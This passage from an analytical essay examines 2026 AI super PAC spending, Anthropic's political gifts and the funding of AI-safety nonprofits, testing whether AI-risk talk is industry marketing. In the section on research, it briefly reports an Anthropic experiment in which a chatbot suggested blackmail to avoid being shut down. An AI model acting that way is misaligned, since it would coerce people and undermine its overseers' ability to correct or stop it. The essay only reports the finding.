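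Andreessen and Horowitz supplied 62% of the total, and their firm had told Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat. This counts against any version of the marketing claim that covers the whole industry. If investors in AI generally expected to profit from fear of it, they would have little reason to put $50 million into defeating candidates who benefit from that fear.

### Why the announced total is larger

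In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That is $59 million more than the federal filings showed eight months later. Some of the difference could be in Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, which doesn't disclose its income, or in state committees such as American Mission Florida, which received $3 million from the network early in 2026. Some could be unpaid pledges. The Brennan Center reported that Andreessen and Horowitz originally pledged $50 million between them, and they paid all of it.

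Some sources say Leading the Future raised $125 million, but that figure probably comes from an earlier announcement that people have since repeated as a filing. Koltai attributes it to FEC filings, and Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, used it in May. If Leading the Future had received $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have had $73 million left. The whole network reported only $34 million in cash in the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a blog's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. The tracker's figure of $75.1 million for the lead committee fits much better. Subtracting $52 million leaves $23 million, and the affiliates could have held the rest of the $34 million.

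The network finished the election with just over $20 million left, according to a WIRED figure cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Subtracting that and the $37.6 million in independent expenditures from $80.8 million leaves about $23 million for everything else, including staff, grants to Build American AI and state politics. In Florida, for example, Leading the Future funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor (KERA News, 2026).

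### Meta's committees, and a large pledge

Axios' *Exclusive: Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported that Meta would put "tens of millions" of its own money into the American Technology Excellence Project, which helps candidates of both parties in state elections. Congress looked unlikely to pass much technology regulation, so state legislatures were the bigger problem for technology companies. Meta later raised its commitment to $65 million and expanded from two committees to four by adding Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that the spending began in Texas, where Meta was building three data centres, and in at least four races for the Illinois legislature.

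*Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that Meta took back $25 million in October 2026. The remaining $40 million equals what Anthropic gave to a nonprofit on the other side of the debate, but Meta, unlike Anthropic, gave its money expressly to elect candidates. Totals based on FEC filings omit Meta's money and so understate how far election spending favoured lighter regulation.

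Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group, pledged around $100 million, and its reported donors include the cryptocurrency investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, according to The Next Web (2026). David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, backs the group. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. The $100 million does not belong in a total with the other groups' figures because it is a pledge rather than spending.

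### Public First Action and Anthropic's gifts

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group that wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to counter Leading the Future. It finances three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

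Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the group in February, saying that "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposed to such efforts. The policies it hoped to advance included disclosure rules for the most powerful models, controls on chip exports and opposition to overriding state laws without stronger federal safeguards. It denied that these policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic.

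In July Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million and stated that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The February announcement did not include that condition, but a spokesman had already described the first gift as restricted, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The condition applies only to Anthropic's money, and using that money for education makes it easier for the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on elections.

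Those other donors are mostly anonymous. According to Koltai's figures from FEC filings, Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. If the group kept to Anthropic's condition, all $24.3 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Transformer used the same reasoning earlier in the year, when the transfers totaled $5.5 million. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given money, but did not name them.

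Transformer found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparent AI companies hides its own funders. Its opponent, Leading the Future, names everyone who gives to its super PACs. Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who openly gave $500,000 to the Public First network, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard".

### Is Anthropic the network's chief funder?

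Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". Public First Action's own claims don't support this if "chiefly" means "mostly". On 30 June the group said it had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given nothing since its original $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The company's share was therefore at most

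$20 million ÷ $80 million = 25%.

Its second gift, three weeks later, would have raised this to

$40 million ÷ $100 million = 40%

if nobody else had given anything in the meantime, and to less if they had. Anthropic is by far the largest donor whose name is public, and critics may mean no more than that.

The $80 million figure comes from a press release, so it could be inflated. Anthropic would have supplied more than half the money by June only if the true total were below $40 million. Carson said in April that the group had over $50 million in cash, which is also self-reported but consistent with the $80 million figure.

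The identity of Public First Action's anonymous donors is a larger uncertainty. They could include Anthropic employees, and the company and its staff together could then have given more than half of the group's money. Outsiders cannot rule this out unless the group names its donors, which the law does not require.

The answer also changes if the question is who paid for the election advertisements. Citation Needed counted $12.9 million in receipts for the super PACs when they had already spent $23.3 million, so its count missed later transfers. Replacing its $8.6 million from Public First Action with Koltai's $24.3 million brings the receipts to about $29 million. Roughly 85% of that came from Public First Action and 11% from Anthropic employees who gave directly to the super PACs. By Anthropic's account of its conditions, the company itself paid for none of the advertisements.

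### What the employees' gifts suggest

The gifts from Anthropic's staff are public because they went directly to super PACs. Dario Amodei gave $1 million on 4 May 2026. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported the gift in July. Between 8 and 11 June, four colleagues gave a further $2,149,900: Peter Lofgren $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000 and Nicholas Joseph $250,000. Leike leads research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A $5,000 gift from another researcher brought the total to $3,154,900.

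These people may have been trying to protect the value of their shares. Whether that would have been sensible depends on how much of the company each of them owns, because a donor pays for the whole gift but receives only a fraction of any benefit to the company. The gift pays for itself if it raises the company's value by

gift ÷ donor's share of the company.

Campaign Legal Center says Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth close to $1 trillion. A researcher who owns 0.01% of such a company and gives $500,000 would break even only if the gift raised the company's value by $5 billion, or 0.5%. One contribution to a congressional primary is very unlikely to do that. A founder who owns 2% would break even on a $1 million gift if it raised the company's value by just $50 million, or 0.005%.

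The ownership shares here are invented, but the difference between small and large owners is real. The researchers' gifts are fairly good evidence that they believe in the cause, whereas Amodei's and the Brockmans' are compatible with either belief or self-interest. With a 2% holding, the Brockmans would recoup their $25 million if it added $1.25 billion to OpenAI's value, an increase of about an eighth of one percent. A federal law that overrode state regulation might well do that. None of this shows that the researchers are right about AI, or that working at Anthropic has not shaped their views.

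### New York's 12th district

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act. By Citation Needed's count, Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, and Jobs and Democracy spent $13.2 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan says Public First spent about $15 million, but that is too high to be consistent with Sledge's total.

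Bores had 1.6 times as much AI money supporting him as opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

Most of the money for Bores arrived late. Jobs and Democracy had spent less than $470,000 on him by the end of March, so it spent at least $12.7 million in the roughly twelve weeks before the vote. The gifts from Anthropic's staff came in the same period. Cohen told Transformer that Leading the Future's spending had prompted his donation. Other donors may have had the same reason, in which case much of the money for Bores was a response to the spending against him.

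One primary is not enough evidence that the money was useless. Bores might have lost by more without it, or Think Big's advertisements might have moved enough votes to beat him despite the larger sum on his side. Unlike campaigns, outside groups must also guess what a candidate wants said. Transformer reported that another super PAC, DREAM NYC, had such close ties to the Bores campaign that a government accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination.

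It is also unclear why investors in AI would spend $8.2 million on a single House seat. Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed tracker, pointed out in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence on federal law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who were considering a position on AI regulation. The result of the primary made that message confusing, because Bores, who helped write a major AI safety law, lost after the industry's investors spent millions against him, but another supporter of AI safety won the nomination. Bores told The Intercept in an interview that he thought the fight had drawn more attention to AI.

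The race is also relevant to the capture version of the marketing claim. More than half of the Public First network's recorded spending went to a candidate best known for a law that covers the largest developers, including Anthropic. If the network were working for Anthropic against smaller rivals, it would more likely have backed someone who wanted licences for every developer. But OpenAI and Google have the same duties under the law, and the spending doesn't show whether the donors hoped to make all the leading companies safer or to slow those two down.

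### What the advertisements said

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI, so voters who saw these advertisements would often not have known they had anything to do with it. Leading the Future had funded both Think Big, which praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". American Mission spent about $372,000 broadcasting one commercial for Gober, in which the closest reference to AI was his support for investing in technology to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

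The Public First super PACs also ran two ads in Texas that did not mention AI. The ad for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, appealed to supporters of President Trump, and the ad for Colin Allred, a Democrat, appealed to Trump's opponents.

If the sales version of the marketing claim is right, companies should pay to publicize AI's dangers. In these elections, people who fear AI paid for millions of dollars of advertising, and some of it didn't mention the danger. This is only weak evidence against the sales version, because election ads are meant to win votes for a candidate rather than to reach the investors and corporate customers who might buy a frightening product. It is better evidence of what campaign professionals on both sides thought would persuade voters.

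Candidates themselves talked about AI much more. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), by a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats and their allies ran advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. By some estimates, Democrats and their allies spent $60 million on the advertisements in those 136 races, about as much as the Leading the Future and Public First networks had spent combined. Some of these advertisements attacked candidates for accepting help from AI super PACs.

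The most common themes in this messaging were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but most of the messaging was not about AI risk. Candidates therefore paid for far more messaging about present harms than about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction had crowded present harms out of politics.

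Leading the Future promoted its policies more openly through Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the new group would run a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Its advertisements are about issues rather than candidates, so they don't appear among the super PACs' independent expenditures. Citation Needed says the group also organises "grassroots" campaigns that present the industry's agenda as having broad public support. Leading the Future pays for part of the group's work, and Transformer considers it almost certain that the group has other donors, whom it does not have to name.

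### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report their donors and whom they pay. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were evading the rule on reporting payments. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations.

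Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company appears to be a genuine vendor dealing at arm's length with the committee it serves, and that both exist to hide the firms that make and place the advertisements. The payments had passed $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny.

The complaint is an allegation, and it doesn't change the main figures. The super PACs still report their donors and the candidates they spend money on. But if Campaign Legal Center is right, nobody outside the network can tell how much of the $37.6 million went to airtime and how much to consultants.

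### The November results

In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures from White's tracker that Stan reported. The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent at least $61 million of this. Smaller spenders include the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

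Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. It spent about $5 million, including money for her primary, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that Alliance for a Better Future also backed losing candidates, spending just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine.

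The pro-regulation side had mixed results too. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to the Democratic incumbent. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican in Colorado, who lost his seat. Stan reported that Public First called the overall outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races had lost.

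White counted nine defeats for cryptocurrency and AI money combined in the first twelve competitive races decided. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, so the tally is a poor measure of how AI money performed.

Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future still had $31 million after the primaries. The group then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for".

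The spending on safe seats has a less dramatic explanation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how crypto committees "back the winners" by giving modest sums to candidates who are certain to win. This rewards friendly legislators and improves the committees' success rate, but it doesn't change who wins. An industry that wants one federal law may gain more from goodwill among people who are sure to be in Congress than from gambling on a close race. This is an ordinary corporate strategy that doesn't require frightening anyone about AI.

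The results do not show that AI money drove voters away, because Republicans also lost close races where AI groups spent little or nothing, including the Texas Senate contest. Altman had concluded in October that such spending was clearly not working. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is more direct evidence of their opinion of the industry.

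## Grant records: who funds risk-focused nonprofits, and their stakes in AI companies

AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 congressional elections. In the same year, foundations and wealthy donors expected to give more than twenty times as much to people and organisations that work on AI risk. If AI risk talk is industry marketing, some of the funding for this work should be traceable to the industry. Before 2026, very little of that funding came directly from AI companies, but most of it passed through funders who had bought shares in Anthropic or whose main donors had.

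### Where grants leave records

Funders' own databases are the quickest source of grant records. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, lists many of its grants online by fund. US tax returns are more complete but come out later. A private foundation has to name every recipient in its return, but the return for 2025 was not due until May 2026, and the foundation could extend the deadline to November. The public may therefore wait 22 months to learn of a grant made in January 2025.

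Often one organisation chooses a grant and a different foundation reports it on its tax return. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through Good Ventures, a foundation that has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Searching tax data for Coefficient's name would miss much of the funding it directs. Funders based in Switzerland, Britain or Sweden may not file in the US.

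People who compile grant records use estimates to fill in what funders don't report. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, runs a database called Trace, which covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders by November 2026. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the grants' topic labels, and that the totals for funders who report nothing are guesses. Trace lists a total of $47 million for one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but itemises only 9% of it.

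Even for Coefficient, three different figures for 2025 are in use.

- Its public lists come to $409 million, by the count in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Of this, $324 million is from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general.
- Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and starting organisations.
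- Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $157 million for technical AI safety alone.

The $409 million is probably a little too high as a measure of spending on AI work, because the general fund can also pay for work on other risks. The figure can also change retroactively. In the second half of September 2026, the general fund's total for 2025 dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

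The lists are much less useful for 2026. They showed $287 million in the autumn, although Coefficient had committed $352 million to AI work in August alone. The missing grants include Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, $160 million to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

### The main funders

The table gives sums for AI risk work in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Manifund, and those for 2026 are largely plans and estimates.

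| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | over 1,000 | The 2026 sum is commitments, some lasting several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly other people's money, which Longview advises them how to give |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | About 85% went to AI in 2025 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | up to 100 | The 2026 budget also covers animal welfare and democracy |
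| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | AI safety only; it also funds work to make AI more capable |
| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | 100 | A target; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; it has published no list of these grants |

Including a few smaller funders, the total is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient supplied 72% of the 2025 total. Its spending on AI work roughly doubled that year, from the $168 million it committed in 2024, and was on course to triple the next year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew more slowly, from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024, then fell before almost doubling in 2026.

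Some of this money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient, for example, granted $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself. Even if every dollar that BlueDot, Manifund and the small Transformative AI Fund gave in 2026 had come from a larger funder on the list, removing that money would lower the total by only $23 million, or about 1%.

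The estimates are a bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation had announced only "$130m+" of the $250 million. Longview has deleted the web page that stated its $200 million target, but the target is believable because the running total it published for AI risk rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026.

Coefficient Giving said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund describes the $1 billion as a budget for catastrophic risks, which would include pandemics, but Coefficient counted more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. Some of the fieldbuilding money supports groups with wider interests. Another $1 billion, often quoted in the same articles, is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

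According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient expected to give away $2 billion in 2026 for all causes. That can't cover $1 billion for health, over $1 billion for AI, the biosecurity grants and its work on farm animals. The most likely explanation is that "commit" and "give" mean different things, since some grants are paid over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Coefficient's AI spending in 2026 will probably fall well short of $1 billion.

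### Research, training and policy

Coefficient's technical grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If these sums are part of its reported AI totals, as the wording suggests, technical research rose from 27% of the money to 45%. The 2026 grants it has chosen to announce continue the trend. They include about $308 million, all for research or data, to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

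A funder that mainly wanted to frighten the public would have cheaper ways to do it. But research can produce frightening material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told reporters that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then found another detail in Anthropic's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (a Washington Post story from April 2026). Anthropic paid for the research and got publicity from it, whether or not it intended to.

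Training has become a large expense too. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that began with five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Coefficient says that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Donors are in effect subsidising the industry by paying to train some of its employees. If risk talk were industry marketing, we would expect the money to flow the other way.

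BlueDot's grants are much smaller. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid" grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people changing careers. Some of these were for biosecurity.

Policy spending is the hardest to separate because Coefficient's announcements don't give a total for it, and one grant to a research institute may pay for both a technical paper and a briefing for legislators. The Future of Life Institute, which spent Musk's gift in 2015, itemises its grants, but the eight it made in 2025 came to only $7.1 million. The largest, $2.3 million, went to a centre for AI risk management, and another $1 million went to the media company HITRECORD.

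### Paying people to talk about AI risk

Risk-focused nonprofits pay for publicity, and have recently started paying social media creators. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew about 8,000 views in total over two years.

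The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media accelerator, and the application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. That is $1.2 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient gave for technical research in 2025. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supports about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and requires that 60% of their output concern AI's effects on society, which can include job automation as well as catastrophe. Nobody has published what ControlAI or the fellowship pays, so total spending on this work could be several times the known amount. Even then, it would be small compared with research funding.

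Recipients do not always agree with their funders. Hank Green, who presents SciShow and made the sponsored episode, told the reporters that he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Funders also limit what they support. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds said it did not want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public discussion of AI. A funder that wanted as much alarm as possible would not set this limit, though a funder worried about its reputation might.

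In a broadly critical thread on Anthropic's finances, Bass (2026) objects that the same donors fund the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI in outlets such as Time and The Verge. Readers can't easily see that a donor has paid for part of a story, and a funder with a view can influence coverage by choosing which reporters to support, even if it never edits their stories. But this objection applies to the donors' beliefs as much as to their investments.

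### Shares in Anthropic

The investments are real. The investors who joined Jaan Tallinn in Anthropic's 2021 funding round included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that has since renamed itself Macroscopic. Moskovitz is Coefficient's main donor, Tallinn long supplied all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Schmidt and his wife fund Schmidt Sciences. The share of 2025 funding that passed through these four funders was

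($409m + $35m + $30m + $10m) ÷ $566m ≈ 85%.

This is the best single number supporting the view that AI risk work depends indirectly on industry money. But it shows who the donors are, not where their money came from. TNW reports that the roughly $7 billion Coefficient has directed since 2014 came overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Facebook's parent, Meta, has spent heavily to stop the kind of regulation that many of Coefficient's grantees want. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until 19 November 2026, so its investors can't have paid for many of the earlier grants by selling shares.

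The largest investor of this kind was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022, FTX and its affiliates invested about $500 million in Anthropic while FTX's charitable fund was making grants for AI risk work. FTX went bankrupt that November, and its administrators later sold the shares to repay customers.

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own their stake personally. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article in which their spokesman said they had moved it to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit from a sale. He declined to name the nonprofit. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

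How closely the field's funding is tied to Anthropic depends on which charity received the couple's shares. The couple could settle that by naming it. Bass says the shares went to Good Ventures and make up most of its portfolio. If so, the couple's own wealth doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the budget of the field's biggest funder does, and so do the jobs of many people who assess Anthropic's models or write about its risks. If the shares went to a charity that works on something else, the connection is much weaker.

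Tallinn's position is less clear. He did not respond to the Inquirer's reporters, and his giving is not slowing. He supplied $34.1 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Moskovitz, who joined as its second donor, gave $29 million.

Coefficient and Anthropic also have personal connections. Joe Carlsmith, who led Coefficient's research into how much was at stake with advanced AI, left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's models (Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists Holden Karnofsky among the organization's key people. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Nothing about these moves is secret or improper, but an auditor in any industry would worry about people moving between a funder and a company the funder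 has reason to watch. Such moves are also close to unavoidable in a field that had perhaps a few dozen people in 2009.

### Money from the companies and their staff

Direct gifts from AI companies were small until 2026. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, set up a safety research fund of just over $10 million. It spent most of the money in 2024 and 2025 and now seems to be winding the fund down. Even if it had spent the whole fund in 2025, that would have been less than 2% of that year's total.

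Companies later promised larger sums. Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, weeks after its chief executive had put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Nvidia set that value itself, for something it produces, and the research could make its customers' products more reliable but have little to do with extinction. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to train AI models, offered $5 million for safety research and excluded start-ups that sell training data. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences are among the backers of a British government alignment fund of over £27 million.

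The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon give far more than these funders. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety but also biological threats, cyberattacks and effects on young people. By November it had not named any recipients. If it does give $250 million in 2026, it will supply about 13% of the field's total in its first year. Its income depends on OpenAI's value, so it fits the term "industry money" better than any other funder in the table.

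Employees may matter more than either. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) calculated from the company's registration documents that its staff held shares and options worth close to $250 billion at the offering price. He cites an estimate that 600 early employees each held more than $100 million. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*).

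Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that Anthropic's founders and employees and the OpenAI Foundation would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Donors who paid out a tenth of that each year would give $37 billion. It would take only 5% of this to match everything that funders expected to spend on AI risk in 2026:

5% × $37 billion = $1.85 billion.

It is uncertain whether anything like that will reach risk-focused nonprofits, because the donors are individuals with their own interests, many outside AI, and share prices can fall. But the current answer to the marketing charge, that the money comes from Facebook and Skype, may be out of date within a year or two.

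Coefficient will probably handle a good part of it. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is accurate about its past, but the claim will be harder to make if Anthropic's staff become its main clients.

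### How funders try to stay independent

In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that, by default, it will immediately donate any shares it gets from its investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. It had begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies as well as making grants. Coefficient says the rule is meant to keep its funding of AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies that the policy would affect. The malaria charity has said that Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

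The rule removes a real conflict of interest. For example, a funder with shares in a company that sells safety audits would gain from any law requiring them. The rule doesn't cover the older and much larger conflict, Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic. It applies "going forward" to Coefficient's own investments, and that stake dates from 2021 and belongs to an unnamed nonprofit.

Astralis, a British and Swedish foundation, is stricter and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. If it reaches its target for 2026, it will supply only about 5% of the field's money. Few organisations are likely to follow its example, because they would have to turn away the largest new source of donations the field has ever had.

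### Buying influence in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Critics told Politico that the network was steering lawmakers toward speculative catastrophes and toward licensing rules that would favour leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

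This is the capture version of the marketing claim, applied to charities, and the method is cheap. Three million dollars is about what OpenAI spent on lobbying in all of 2025, and a fellow inside an office may help draft the questions that lobbyists have to answer. Berger has since described something similar as a benefit, telling Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire those experts.

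Groups other than those worried about extinction also pay for fellows in Congress. Scientific societies have done so since the 1970s. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The practice is ordinary because legislators with few technical staff will accept help from whoever offers it, but it is not harmless.

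By 2026 the accusation had grown. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI, and super PACs allied with the industry accused the movement of promoting regulation that would help Anthropic. Bass describes a loop in which Anthropic's rising value pays for more warnings, the warnings create demand for evaluators, and the evaluators depend on the same fund. One of his examples is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which he concludes is effectively on Anthropic's payroll.

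Besides shared funding, the loop requires grantees to hold back criticism of Anthropic, or donors to punish those who don't. Bass treats the incentive as proof of this behaviour, but the visible evidence looks different. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped to create it. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, two months before his shares were due to vest. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has no sympathy for the warning and sees an organised group's publicity strategy behind it, but he calls Coxon's fears heartfelt (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026).

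Goertzel and Bass describe different things. A network that coordinates because its members share an ideology can have too much influence over legislators, and there is a good case that this one did in 2023. But it isn't marketing unless its purpose, or at least the reason for its prominence, is commercial. The objection that the fellowships give a few billionaires' beliefs too much weight in Congress would apply even if none of those billionaires had ever owned shares in Anthropic.

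Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, offered a milder criticism from inside the movement. He told the Inquirer that people in AI safety were not raising the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies badly. This seems to me the most plausible way for the shares to matter, but it is nearly impossible to detect in grant records because they don't include proposals that nobody wrote.

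### When success would make the donor poorer

Tallinn's stated priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Policies like these would very probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, since investors have priced the company for fast growth.

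Suppose a donor holds $5 billion in shares and spends $100 million on a campaign that makes a law 10 percentage points more likely. (All the figures are invented.) If the law would cut the company's value by 10%, the donor should expect to lose $50 million on the shares in addition to the $100 million. For the campaign to pay for itself, the law would have to raise the company's value by

$100 million ÷ (10% × $5 billion) = 20%.

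A donor with a stake in Anthropic might profit from a law that crippled the company's rivals, but almost certainly not from a limit on the speed of AI development that also applied to Anthropic. Grants supporting such a limit are therefore good evidence that the donor is sincere about AI risk, while grants supporting laws that would affect only Anthropic's competitors are evidence of the opposite. A donor's public statements are weaker evidence than either kind of grant because they require no spending.

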